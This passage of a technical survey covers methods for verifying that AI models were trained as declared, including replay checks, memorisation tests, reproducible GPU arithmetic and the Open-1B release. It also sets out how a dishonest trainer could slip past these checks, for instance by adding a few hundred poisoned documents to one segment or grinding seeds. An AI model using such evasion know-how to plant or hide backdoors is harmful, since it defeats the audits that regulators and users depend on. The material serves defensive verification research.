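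A margin of 60 degrees can expose a log with no real training in it, but it leaves a lot of room for a trainer to nudge genuine updates in a harmful direction. *OVIG* reports that such tampering passed the original Proof-of-Learning comparison even with a checkpoint at every step. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists a forgery-resistant version of Proof-of-Learning as future research. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced post-training, still uses measurements from the run to help choose which segments to check, and cites Proof-of-Learning as a direct precedent.

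### SciCheck: random segments and public commitments

In SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues also re-run segments but choose them at random, so the trainer can't steer the checker towards segments it trained honestly. As described earlier, they measure each error against how far the weights moved in that segment, which is close to the fix that Fang and colleagues proposed.

SciCheck is meant for scientists who verify one another's results. Before starting a run they want verified, trainers publish a "blueprint" that fixes the data, architecture, settings and procedure. They can experiment privately beforehand, and they can post another blueprint if the checker rejects the run, but every attempt stays on the public record. Fixing the data and settings in advance should make the earlier forgeries harder, because those relied on choosing the data or the settings to fit the log. However, Nguyen and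 colleagues did not test such forgeries.

They also reduce the storage that Proof-of-Learning requires. At the end of each epoch, the trainer puts all its checkpoints into one hash tree and publishes the root. The checker then draws segments from that epoch, and the trainer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. For one network with 300,000 weights, this cut peak storage from 2.3 gigabytes to 140 megabytes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the trainer can't use past draws to work out when the last one has been made.

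### The statistical judge

In SciCheck's second check, which uses no checkpoints, the checker trains a reference model under the same blueprint and records summary figures for every batch, such as the loss, the size of the gradient and the share of its entries that are positive. A small neural network learns what normal sequences of these figures look like and flags abnormal stretches in the trainer's run.

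A simpler test uses only the "effective signal", which is the square of the average gradient entry divided by the average of the squared entries. It is close to 1 when the entries mostly agree and close to 0 when they cancel out. If a trainer flips the sign of a share s of the entries, their sizes stay the same, so the bottom of the fraction does not change. But a share 1 − s still pulls in the original direction and a share s now pulls against it, so the average shrinks to about 1 − 2s of its old value. The effective signal therefore falls to

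(1 − 2s)²

of what it was. Flipping 10% of the entries leaves 64% of the signal, flipping 30% leaves 16%, and flipping half leaves almost nothing. SciCheck rejects a run whose average is below 40% of the checker's own, which by this formula should catch flips above roughly 14 to 18%. The experiments agreed. The test caught every run with 30% or 50% of entries flipped. At 10%, it caught none on two of the three kinds of network and 29% on the third.

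### What SciCheck caught

Nguyen and colleagues tested three kinds of small network, each at three sizes between about 100,000 and 500,000 weights. Their simulated cheats flipped gradients, fabricated parts of runs and trained on corrupted data. The corrupted data had wrong labels for the classifiers and inverted images for the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The researchers trained 2,700 runs in total, including 1,080 that repeated part of the experiment with changes only to the checker's own training.

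They report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of cheating runs that the check catches with the share of its rejections that are correct. A perfect check scores 1, and rejecting every run would have scored 0.40 here. The statistics-only column shows the judge's score after they tuned the judge for each kind of network.

| Network and task | F1, full check | F1, statistics only | Honest runs rejected by full check |
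|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, particle-physics data | 0.966 | 0.558 | 0% |
| Image classifier, cats and dogs | 0.906 | 0.433 | 4.4% |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 0.976 | 0.609 | 0% |

The full check rejected every run with flipped gradients or corrupted data. The only cheats it missed were fabricated runs, mostly those in which the trainer had made up just a tenth of the record. These results probably overstate how well the method defends against backdoors, because the gradients were flipped at every step and the corrupted examples were spread through the whole dataset, so any segment the checker picked would reveal the cheating. A trainer who tampered with only one segment would usually go undetected.

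The scores came almost entirely from replay. Removing the statistical judge did not change the scores for the simple network and the autoencoder. It raised the image classifier's score to 0.922, because the judge had wrongly rejected some honest runs.

### Why the statistics missed fabricated runs

To fabricate part of a run, the simulated trainer stopped early and filled the rest of the record with figures from the last genuine epoch, plus a little random noise. These figures looked like real training because they came from real training. Nguyen and colleagues compared randomly chosen pairs of fabricated and honest runs, and none of their three anomaly detectors rated the fabricated run as more suspicious more than 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. For runs with corrupted data, SciCheck's own detector scored 98% on the simple network and 100% on the autoencoder. Nguyen and colleagues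 had also added a test for copied stretches, but the noise defeated it.

Better statistics would not solve this, because the trainer supplies the figures and could submit those from a separate honest run. Replay tests the computation itself. In the fabricated segments, the recorded weights did not change, but the checker's replay produced different weights, so any fully fabricated segment that the checker drew failed.

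### What the check costs

The complete check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model. Most of that time went to the reference run, which is as long as the trainer's own. Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, while retraining a 300,000-weight network took 6 to 25 seconds. Since the statistical judge added so little, a checker could probably leave it out and do only enough honest training to set the tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues did not test how much honest training that would require. With too few honest segments, the checker might set the tolerance too low and reject honest trainers.

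## Proof-of-Training-Data: checking which data a run used

SciCheck's statistical judge failed on fabricated runs because it relied on figures that the trainer supplied. An earlier paper, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), avoids this by having the checker compute the figures from the saved checkpoints. Its problem, Proof-of-Training-Data, is for a trainer to convince a checker that a model came from the declared data and no other. This is harder than Proof-of-Learning, which only has to stop forgers who use less computation than real training would take. A developer who wants to hide forbidden data from a regulator may be willing to use more than that.

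### The training transcript

The trainer gives the checker a training transcript, which consists of the declared inputs and the checkpoints up to the released model. A valid transcript must meet two conditions, which Choi and colleagues call faithfulness and uniqueness.

A transcript is faithful if training on the declared data, with the declared settings, produces the recorded checkpoints. It is unique if the trainer can't find a second dataset that would also lead to the same final weights through training that looks honest. Without uniqueness, a checker could receive two valid transcripts for one model. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that the checker would then not know which examples had trained it. In the simplest forgery of this kind, the trainer declares that the run started from the finished weights and took no steps.

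Choi and colleagues do not prove that their scheme guarantees either condition. They offer a set of tests and try them against known attacks.

### Why test every segment

A government that repeated every model's full training run would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Spot checks often miss a forger who falsifies only some of the checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues therefore replay only a few segments and add tests that need little enough compute to run on all of them. The checker looks for sudden changes in the loss, unusually large movements of the weights, and signs that each checkpoint came from the data declared for it. The checker then selects any suspicious segments for replay, along with a few chosen at random.

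### The memorisation test

For a short time after training on a text, a language model predicts that text better than similar texts it has never seen. Each checkpoint should therefore show this effect on the data from the training segment just before it. To measure the effect, the checker needs held-out texts, which come from the same source but the trainer did not use. The memorisation of a text is the average loss on the held-out texts minus the loss on that text.

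Suppose that before a training segment, the average held-out loss is 3.20 and the loss on one of the segment's texts is 3.18. The text's memorisation is the difference, 0.02. After the segment, the losses are 3.19 and 3.10, so its memorisation is 0.09. The increase of 0.07 suggests that the model trained on this text in this segment.

One text proves little, because the jumps vary a lot. The checker takes a sample and asks what share of the declared texts the trainer could have skipped. First, the checker finds a cut-off below which the lowest 10% of the held-out texts' jumps fall. Texts that the model trained on should rarely fall below it, whereas skipped texts should behave like held-out ones and do so 10% of the time. The test statistic is a ratio:

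λ = (share of declared texts below the cut-off) / (share of held-out texts below the cut-off)

For example, suppose that only 1% of the texts the model trained on fall below the cut-off, compared with 10% of skipped texts. If the trainer skipped half of the segment, a sample of 1,000 declared texts should contain about 50 skipped texts and 5 trained texts below the cut-off. That is 5.5% of the sample, so λ is 5.5/10, or 0.55. The checker concludes that the trainer skipped at most 55% of the segment, which is close to the true 50%. If the trainer had skipped nothing, λ would be 1/10, and the checker could rule out skipping more than 10%.

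The ratio is an upper limit because texts from the honest part can only add to the count. A high λ is therefore a reason to replay the segment and does not prove cheating. The calculation assumes that the trainer skipped texts at random. A trainer who left out texts that closely resemble others in the segment might keep λ low, since the model would learn much of their content anyway. Choi and colleagues note that even with random skipping, chance variation can push λ slightly below the true share, as it did in one of their experiments.

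### What the test detected

The main experiments used the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Choi and colleagues trained it on web pages for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They also examined published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers had released the exact order of the training data. The Pythia models they examined had 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights.

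In GPT-2, average memorisation of a segment's texts peaked at the checkpoint right after that segment and then faded. The pattern disappeared when the researchers tested the checkpoints against a different data order. A sample of 1% of the data was enough to see the pattern, and sometimes 0.1% was. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. In the last 18 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, texts from the latest segment were hard to tell apart from held-out ones, though the largest model still showed a clear difference. This weakness matters because little training remains to overwrite whatever the trainer does near the end of a run.

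To test for removed data, the researchers skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of GPT-2's training data. With a 1% sample, λ, the estimated upper limit on the share of data skipped, consistently separated honest segments from those with missing data, even when only 5% was skipped. The test worked less well on the smallest Pythia model, where even honest segments had a λ too high to be a useful limit. On the largest Pythia model, with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, honest segments had a λ of about 0.05, low enough to rule out skipping more than about 5% of the data.

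The test also exposed invented checkpoints. Choi and colleagues joined two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint, much like the forgery Proof-of-Learning was built to catch. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints lacked the fading memory of earlier segments that a continuous run would have left. A forger can hide the jump by filling the gap with weighted averages of the two models, and carefully chosen averages also kept the loss curve smooth. But the averaged models had never trained on the declared texts, so they showed no memory of them. The forger could create that memory by briefly training each averaged model on the right segment, though Choi and colleagues suggest that the extra movement of the weights might reveal this.

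### Where the 1.3% comes from

Choi and colleagues estimate that these tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original run. For each segment, the checker computes the loss on a 1% sample four times, twice on the declared texts (before and after the segment), once on held-out texts, and once on texts from elsewhere in the run. Computing a loss takes a forward pass, which is about a third of the computation in a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or roughly 1.3%.

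This does not include replay. Replaying one of GPT-2's 18 segments takes another 5.6% of the run's compute, over four times as much as all the lighter tests together. For runs on hardware the checker can't afford, Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer could re-run a disputed segment and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The checker would then apply the lighter tests to the new checkpoints, and this would repeat until the segments were short enough to replay.

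### Starting weights and data order

The memorisation test addresses faithfulness, but uniqueness requires other measures. A forger who can choose the starting weights can place them close to the target, and one who can choose the examples or their order can steer training towards the target. Zhang and colleagues exploited this kind of freedom to forge Proof-of-Learning proofs.

Choi and colleagues remove most of the trainer's freedom to choose the seed by deriving it from the data. The trainer hashes every training example, joins the hashes, adds a 32-bit number of their own choice, and hashes the result to get the seed. Public formulas turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data, and the examples at the end of that order become the held-out set. Changing one character of one example changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order, so a forger can't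 design an example to suit the weights the model will have when it reaches that example. The checker can recompute the seed from the hashes and the trainer's number, without seeing the examples.

The checker must then confirm that the run followed this order. For each text sampled from a segment, they note whether its jump in memorisation is above the median for the whole training set. If the declared order is false, each text has a 50% chance of being above the median, so 70 or more texts in a sample of 100 would be above it only about once in 25,000 tries.

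Choi and colleagues argue informally that, for ordinary neural networks, a forger has no hope of finding a seed whose run ends at the target weights. The units within a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, and even ten units have 3.6 million arrangements. Each arrangement is a different set of weights, and training from a random start is equally likely to end at any of them. The argument assumes, without proof, that these sets lie far apart. It fails for the simplest linear models, where every start leads to the same solution.

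The scheme still leaves the trainer some choice of random seed. The 32-bit number, which lets developers run several experiments on one dataset, allows about 4.3 billion seeds, and a trivial edit to the data provides more. A trainer can therefore make many honest runs and release whichever has the properties they want, with a valid transcript. Some properties can be checked without training. For example, getting five particular documents into the last of 18 segments, where the model has least time to forget them, takes about 1.9 million tries on average, and each try only requires a new shuffle. The remedy is to take the number from the checker or a public source after the trainer has committed to the data, and to count abandoned runs.

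*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that a trainer who uses the prescribed data and algorithm can still plant a backdoor in some simple types of model by controlling the randomness. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can detect the backdoor, even with full access to the model and its training data.

### Data the trainer did not declare

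The memorisation test can show that a model trained on the declared texts, but not that it trained only on them. The checker can only measure memorisation of texts they have, and a dishonest trainer will not hand over texts it used secretly. Sampling more of the declared texts does not solve this problem.

Choi and colleagues added data to a single segment of GPT-2's training, either 50% more web text or 5% more material from GitHub, a site that hosts computer code. The memorisation test with a 1% sample detected neither addition, but two other checks did. The weights moved further than in neighbouring segments, and replaying the segment with only the declared data produced clearly different weights. Replaying also revealed an addition of about 3% to a segment of the smallest Pythia model's training.

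A trainer could try to suppress the unusual movement by skipping as much declared data as they add, but large omissions would raise λ. They could also secretly lower the learning rate, a tactic Choi and colleagues did not test. Spreading the additions across the whole run would hide the contrast between segments, but then almost any segment the checker replayed would reveal them. The safest way to cheat is to add a little data to very few segments, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge their protocol would miss. They conclude that the protocol cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or the use of particular copyrighted works.

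The tested additions were far larger than a backdoor may need. Each GPT-2 segment contained about 490 million tokens (words or parts of words), so a 5% addition is nearly 25 million. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. At 1,000 tokens each, they would total 250,000 tokens, or about 0.05% of a segment. Removing the same amount of declared text to make room would barely change λ. Replaying the segment might still reveal the difference if the tolerance were tight enough, but the checker would have no reason to choose that segment based on the tests that take less compute than replay.

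### Later assessments

Earlier in 2023, *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposed a public trust for training data and treated whether a developer had also used other data as a separate question. A developer could train on privately collected data first and then on the trust's data. The proposal relies on Proof-of-Learning's replay to catch this.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* repeats the concern about small harmful additions and lists several other limits. Choi and colleagues tested attacks only on language models and only one at a time, although a real cheat could combine them. The trainer has to reveal data, weights and code to the checker. The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, a common post-training method in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the trainer has to derive the seed from the data before those attempts exist.

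Researchers who study AI treaties are similarly cautious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well training transcripts resist determined cheating, and warns that it may be impossible to know whether a given transcript is the only feasible one for a set of weights. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem. For instance, the declared code could itself contain the extra training material, and a replay would then match.

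Developers of later replay systems give the memorisation test a smaller role. Liu and Sharma report that it detected added data much less often than their own system did. *OVIG* reports that targeted tampering succeeded as often under an adapted version of the test as with no check.

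## Making different GPUs give the same numbers

If a checker can reproduce the trainer's numbers exactly, the tolerance can be zero, and the checker will detect any alteration in a segment it replays. A checker whose GPUs differ from the trainer's can still match the numbers if the trainer records information that lets the checker correct its rounding, if both sides use software that makes the arithmetic the same on their GPUs, or if the checker imitates the trainer's GPU.

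### Rounding logs

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) uses rounding to remove disagreements between GPUs, which first appear in the last digits of a number. The trainer computes in a 64-bit format, which holds more digits than the model needs, and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. This usually removes the disagreement, but it fails when the results from two GPUs fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, the midpoint between two neighbouring 32-bit numbers.

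Their paper gives an example with 32-bit sums rounded to 16 bits. The 16-bit format can hold 23.375 and 23.390625 but nothing in between, so the boundary is at 23.3828125. Adding the same three numbers in two orders gives:

(10.02 + 13.1628132) + 0.2 = 23.3828144, which rounds to 23.390625

(10.02 + 0.2) + 13.1628132 = 23.3828125, which rounds to 23.375

The first sum lies just above the boundary and rounds up. The second lies exactly on it, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down. Rounding therefore increases the difference between the sums from two millionths to about 8,000 times that.

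The trainer therefore also logs which way it rounded. If the trainer's GPU got the first sum, the log entry is "up". A checker whose GPU got the second sum reads the entry, rounds up, and gets the same 23.390625.

Copying every entry would cause new errors. Suppose the trainer's result is 23.375001 and the checker's is 23.374999. Both round to 23.375, but the trainer rounds down and the checker rounds up. If the checker copied "down", it would get 23.359375, the next number below. So the trainer records a direction only when a result is far enough from the number it rounds to, and otherwise writes "ignore". This works only if the difference between the GPUs is always small compared with the gap between neighbouring numbers. That held in the experiments, but nobody has proved it.

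Random numbers needed a separate fix. Given the same seed, one of PyTorch's random-number functions produced identical output on five NVIDIA GPU models only when generating 40,960 numbers or fewer, so Srivastava and colleagues generated longer sequences in blocks of that size.

### What the logs cost

They tested the method on an A40, a Titan Xp and an RTX 2080 Ti, three types of NVIDIA GPU. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch, and fine-tuned the 117-million-weight GPT-2 on Shakespeare. Every pairing of trainer and checker produced identical weights. Without the logs, 64-bit training with rounding still produced different weights on different GPUs.

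| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Checker's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed log | 96 MB | 20 MB |

The baseline leaves out only the rounding and the disk writes, so these times apparently don't include the slowdown from moving to 64-bit arithmetic, which Srivastava and colleagues list as a separate limitation.

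Storage is the bigger problem. ResNet-50's 100 passes through its data take about 78,000 steps, so a complete log would fill about 7.5 terabytes. The GPT-2 log takes 20 megabytes per step, far less than the 2.78 gigabytes that Proof-of-Learning would need if it saved the weights at every step. But the log has an entry for every number that every layer produces, so it grows with the amount of text in a step. These steps contained only 512 tokens, while the GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used to test their memorisation method had about 490,000 tokens per step. At the same rate, its log would take about 19 gigabytes per step, which is more than saving the weights would need.

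Nearly all of this storage is wasted. The checker had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, out of 456 million logged values for ResNet-50 and 92 million for GPT-2. When the researchers rounded more coarsely, clearing the last five binary digits as well, the checker needed no corrections. But the trainer can't yet predict which values the checker will need, so it has to log them all.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some influence over the replay. A trainer who knows the checker's GPU could find n results near a boundary, try both directions for each, and choose among up to 2^n models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, because every candidate still comes from the declared data and settings. In their tests, the distance between models trained on different GPUs was about 1.1, compared with 133 between models trained on the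 data in different orders. Their argument depends on the checker following the log only where its own result is also near a boundary. The published correction rule does not include this test, so a careful checker would have to add it.

### Verde: settling a dispute with a referee

If a checker repeats a run and gets different weights, outsiders still have to decide which side made the mistake. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to settle this with very little computation. A client gives the same job to two or more trainers, and a referee, who may be the client, steps in if their results differ. The trainers could instead prove cryptographically that they ran the job correctly, but producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself.

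Verde requires all honest parties to get identical bits, so Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library of operations with a fixed order of arithmetic. Donaghy and colleagues later used RepOps to train OPEN-1B.

Suppose two trainers start a run of 100,000 steps from the same weights and report different final weights. The referee asks each for the hash of its training state after step 50,000. If the hashes match, the trainers diverged in the second half of the run; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The referee then asks for the hashes at the middle of that half, and keeps halving the disputed stretch until it reaches a single step where the trainers agree on the state before it but not after it. This takes at most 17 halvings, because 2^17 is 131,072, which is more than 100,000.

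Arun and colleagues use fewer rounds with more hashes in each. With 20 hashes per round, the disputed stretch shrinks to 5,000 steps, then 250, then 13, then one, which takes four rounds. The trainers save 20 checkpoints during the original run and later re-run the disputed stretches to produce the finer hashes. Re-running adds about 5% to the computation. With 100 hashes per round, they need three rounds and add about 1% to the computation, but they need five times the storage. For a model with 8 billion weights in 32-bit format, 20 copies of the weights alone take 640 gigabytes.

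The referee could now repeat the disputed step, but even one step of a large model needs a lot of memory. Verde therefore divides the step into its individual operations, such as matrix multiplications, and both trainers send a hash for each one. The hash covers the type of operation, its inputs and its outputs. At the first operation where the hashes differ, the referee looks for the cause:

- If the trainers performed different operations, the referee checks which one belongs to the model the client specified.
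- If they used different inputs, the referee traces the input to its source. The source is either the agreed starting state or an earlier operation on which the trainers agreed, so the hashes show who changed it.
- If the inputs match and the outputs differ, the referee computes that one operation. This takes roughly a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

One honest trainer is enough because each operation has only one correct result, which the honest trainer will have recorded. Anyone with a different final model must have got at least one operation wrong, and the search finds such an operation. An honest trainer therefore wins even against nine others who agree on a false result. If all the trainers are dishonest, the referee rejects all but one and accepts a wrong model, unless they all submit the same wrong model, in which case there is no dispute.

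In a check of a released model, the two parties could be the original trainer and a checker, with a regulator or court as referee. The referee would need little computing power, but the checker would still have to repeat the whole training run.

RepOps slows that run down further. Arun and colleagues compared it with ordinary 32-bit software on single GPUs. Training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama took 126% longer. The slowdown would be greater compared with the 16-bit formats that developers normally use, because 32-bit training is itself slower. These measurements cover only the arithmetic, and Arun and colleagues do not report a complete dispute over a training run.

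*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) keeps the referee but drops the requirement for identical bits. It measures in advance how much each operation's results vary between GPUs, and the search is for an operation whose results differ by more than this tolerance. The ordinary software can stay in place, and the method added only 0.3% delay on an 8-billion-weight language model. However, the paper tests the method on running finished models. In training, small accepted differences would carry over into every later step.

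### RepDL: one permitted answer for each operation

RepOps follows the approach of RepDL, an open-source library from Microsoft (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025). For basic functions such as logarithms, where libraries often disagree in the last digit, RepDL returns the number closest to the true value, so only one answer is possible. It adds numbers in a fixed order.

Adding in a fixed order need not leave most of the GPU idle, because a GPU can compute many separate sums at once. Some layers of ResNet-50 contain 802,816 independent sums for each image, and an A100 has 6,912 ordinary cores, so there are enough sums to keep every core busy even if each sum is computed from beginning to end on a single core.

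Xie, Zhang and Chen call the slowdown mild but publish no timings. The training example for Microsoft's *RepDL* is a small classifier of handwritten digits. It comes with a hash that users should be able to reproduce on any supported device. The library covers only some of PyTorch's functions, and Microsoft offers it for research rather than production.

A recent experiment supports the principle. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* tested seven matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100. Routines with a fixed order of operations and 32-bit arithmetic always gave the same bits on all three GPUs, but NVIDIA's standard library never did.

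Those routines, like RepDL, avoid the low-precision arithmetic of Tensor Cores, NVIDIA's fast matrix units, which developers of large models rely on heavily.

### Hawkeye: imitating the trainer's GPU

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out the Tensor Cores' undocumented rules by experiment. They aim to let a trainer use ordinary software at full speed while the checker reproduces the Tensor Cores' results on a CPU. The checker only has to know which GPU the trainer used.

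They fed the units inputs chosen to reveal how they work internally. One test adds 1, −1 and a tiny number. The true answer is the tiny number, but a unit that keeps too few digits loses it next to the 1 and returns 0. On NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, the smallest power of two that the unit didn't lose was 2^−24. When the tiny number was three quarters of that, the unit returned 0 instead of rounding up, so it cuts off the extra digits.

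Other tests showed the order in which the GPUs add numbers. For 16-bit inputs, Ampere adds the running total and the first eight products together, then adds the next eight. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, adds all sixteen products and the running total at once and keeps one more binary digit than Ampere does.

Badash and colleagues turned these rules into simulators and compared them with real GPUs from the Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace generations. They tested two 16-bit formats and one 8-bit format. Every bit matched in 100,000 multiplications of random 16-by-16 matrices, and they also report a complete match with 4,096-by-4,096 matrices.

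The simulators are slow. One multiplication of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, one training step for a model with a billion weights and 500,000 tokens requires about as much arithmetic as 22,000 such multiplications, which would take the same processor about 10 to 13 days. Badash and colleagues have not optimised the code and suggest moving it to GPUs. They also argue that an auditor has to repeat a computation only once, but at this speed the auditor could replay very few steps.

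They have not yet reproduced a whole model or training step. Attention and other operations need their own analysis, and so does the software that divides a large multiplication into small ones. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) have solved much of the division problem for cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed matrix library. They inferred its order of addition and wrote GPU routines that match it bit for bit on the H100, GB200 and GB300, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. They also warn that if the driver finishes compiling a program as it loads, a driver update can change the bits of the result. A trainer who wants to allow this kind of replay should therefore record the driver version too.

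Hawkeye is one of several simulators, and not the broadest. In *MMA-Sim*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already reproduced the matrix units of eight NVIDIA and two AMD GPU generations, testing each instruction on more than a million sets of random inputs. The toolbox in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) extends to the newer H200 and B200.

### CertiSum: sums that never round

Simulation is unnecessary if the GPU's rounding never affects the result. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) achieves this for training in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Each number is one of fifteen values between −6 and 6, multiplied by a scale shared by a block of 32 numbers. All fifteen values are multiples of one half. Counted in halves, they are whole numbers no larger than 12, and their products are no larger than 144. The GPU's 32-bit running total can hold every whole number up to 16,777,216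 exactly. If all the blocks have the same scale, the GPU can add more than 116,000 products without rounding, so the order of addition makes no difference.

Blocks with different scales use up this room faster, so CertiSum checks whether a sum was guaranteed to be exact and uses slower exact methods when there is no guarantee.

Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, for 200 steps on an AMD MI350X and an NVIDIA GB200. The weights and optimizer values matched bit for bit. When they used the manufacturers' own matrix libraries instead, the losses on the two GPUs differed from the first step onward, by as much as 13% on web text. In another test on AMD hardware, they changed the number of GPUs several times during the run without changing the result. This would help a checker who has fewer GPUs than the trainer.

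Training steps took 12% to 77% longer with CertiSum than in ordinary 4-bit training. With larger inputs, CertiSum was still about as fast as, or faster than, ordinary 16-bit training. But 200 steps of 4,096 tokens each is a tiny amount of training for a model of this size.

### Who pays, and what the trainer has to change

| Method | Change required of the trainer | Measured cost | Largest demonstration |
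|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs | Higher precision, rounding and logging | Trainer 1.2–1.4 times as long, checker 1.3–1.7 times, plus storage | Full training of ResNet-50; fine-tuning of GPT-2 |
| Verde with RepOps | Special library and saved checkpoints | 1.7–4.7 times as long for a billion-weight Llama, for each party | Timings on models of up to 8 billion weights |
| RepDL | Special library | No timings | Handwritten-digit classifier |
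| Hawkeye | None | About 50 seconds per large matrix multiplication, for the checker | Single matrix multiplications |
| CertiSum | Special library and 4-bit training | 1.1–1.8 times as long, for each party | 200 steps of an 8-billion-weight model |

With every method except Hawkeye, the trainer has to do extra work throughout the run to make it reproducible, even if nobody ever checks it. That is a lot to ask of a company spending heavily on computation, and if the trainer declines, the checker can only test whether the results match within a tolerance. Hawkeye moves the extra work to the checker, who can limit it by replaying a small sample. It is also the only one of these methods that might work on a finished run, provided the trainer kept the checkpoints and recorded the hardware and software.

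Identical results on different hardware also restore some of the protection against corrupted tools that Wheeler's second compiler gives ordinary software. CertiSum, for example, defines each sum's result as the exact total rounded once, so another team could write its own version, run it on another manufacturer's GPUs, and expect to get the same bits as an honest trainer.

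## Open-1B: a language model whose every training step can be re-run exactly

The demonstrations of exact replay described so far used small models or a few hundred steps. In September 2026 Gensyn, a machine-learning company, released Open-1B, a language model whose entire pretraining run outsiders can repeat and check for an exact match. Donaghy and colleagues trained it with RepOps, the company's library of reproducible operations. They published the weights, the full dataset, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps, a hash for every step, and a program for re-running the steps. They trained the model on a cluster of H100s, but the program also runs on consumer NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors, and should produce identical bits on all of them.

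Open-1B's developers wanted re-runs to match the original training exactly because earlier checks could miss a backdoor that needs only a few training examples. One consumer machine can't repeat the whole run in a reasonable time, so they want many volunteers to check parts of it.

### What RepOps fixes

In *Introducing REE*, Ortega, Decker and Boneville describe RepOps as part of a Gensyn product for reproducing the outputs of finished models. The library adds numbers in one fixed order on all hardware. For key mathematical functions, it returns the exact answer rounded once, as RepDL does. Donaghy and colleagues describe several other differences between machines that they had to remove.

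Hardware can round the calculation a × b + c, which makes up most of a matrix multiplication, in two ways. Some instructions round only at the end, and others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. If the machine rounds it to 1.02 before subtracting, the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0001. Compilers choose between the two methods on their own, and differently for different hardware, but RepOps always rounds twice.

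Hardware also differs in how it handles extremely small numbers (below about 10^−38 in the common 32-bit format). Apple GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. RepOps replaces them with zero everywhere because it can't make an Apple GPU keep them. Getting identical results on different machines generally requires limiting them all to what the least capable one can do.

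Random numbers are hard to reproduce on a GPU. Most generators compute each number from the previous one, and a GPU runs thousands of these sequences in parallel, so the numbers a program gets depend on how the GPU divides the work. RepOps computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the list. The 5,000th number is the same whether one core computes the whole list or a thousand cores share it. A checker can therefore regenerate Open-1B's starting weights from its seed, 42. After that, the run needed random numbers only for the order of the data, because the team avoided dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of the network during training.

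### One data order for any number of GPUs

A checker with one GPU also has to process the same text in each step as a cluster of 48 GPUs. Ordinary data loaders can repeat the order of the text on the same cluster, but the text in each batch changes with the number of GPUs.

Open-1B's loader sets the order of the training data before it divides any work. One random sequence determines which of four sources (web pages, educational web pages, code, and science and mathematics) supplies the next document. Other random sequences shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. The loader joins the chosen documents end to end and cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. The model has to predict every token in a window after the first, so it makes 4,096 predictions per window.

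The loader assigns windows to GPUs only after that. It divides each window's number by the number of GPUs and uses the remainder. With 48 GPUs, window 70 goes to GPU 22, and with 8 GPUs it goes to GPU 6, but its text and training step stay the same. Each checkpoint comes with a short record of the loader's position, so a checker can start in the middle of the run without regenerating everything before that point.

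### Replaying a cluster's step on one device

During the main part of the run, each step used 1,152 windows, or about 4.7 million tokens. The cluster had six machines with eight GPUs each. Every GPU processed 24 windows, four at a time, and the cluster then added up the gradients from all 48 GPUs.

NVIDIA's communication library normally does this addition, in an order that depends on the number of machines and how they are connected. When Donaghy and colleagues added the gradients from the GPUs of one machine on a single device, the result agreed with the library's to about one part in 100 billion, but the bits differed. They therefore wrote their own communication routines with a fixed order, which the checker follows:

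1. Load the training state and the data position from a checkpoint.
2. Compute the gradients for the first GPU's six groups of four windows, and add them in order.
3. Do the same for the other seven GPUs in that machine, adding each total to a running sum.
4. Repeat this for the other five machines.
5. Combine the six machine totals, M1 to M6, in the cluster's order: ((M1 + M2) + (M3 + M4)) + (M5 + M6).
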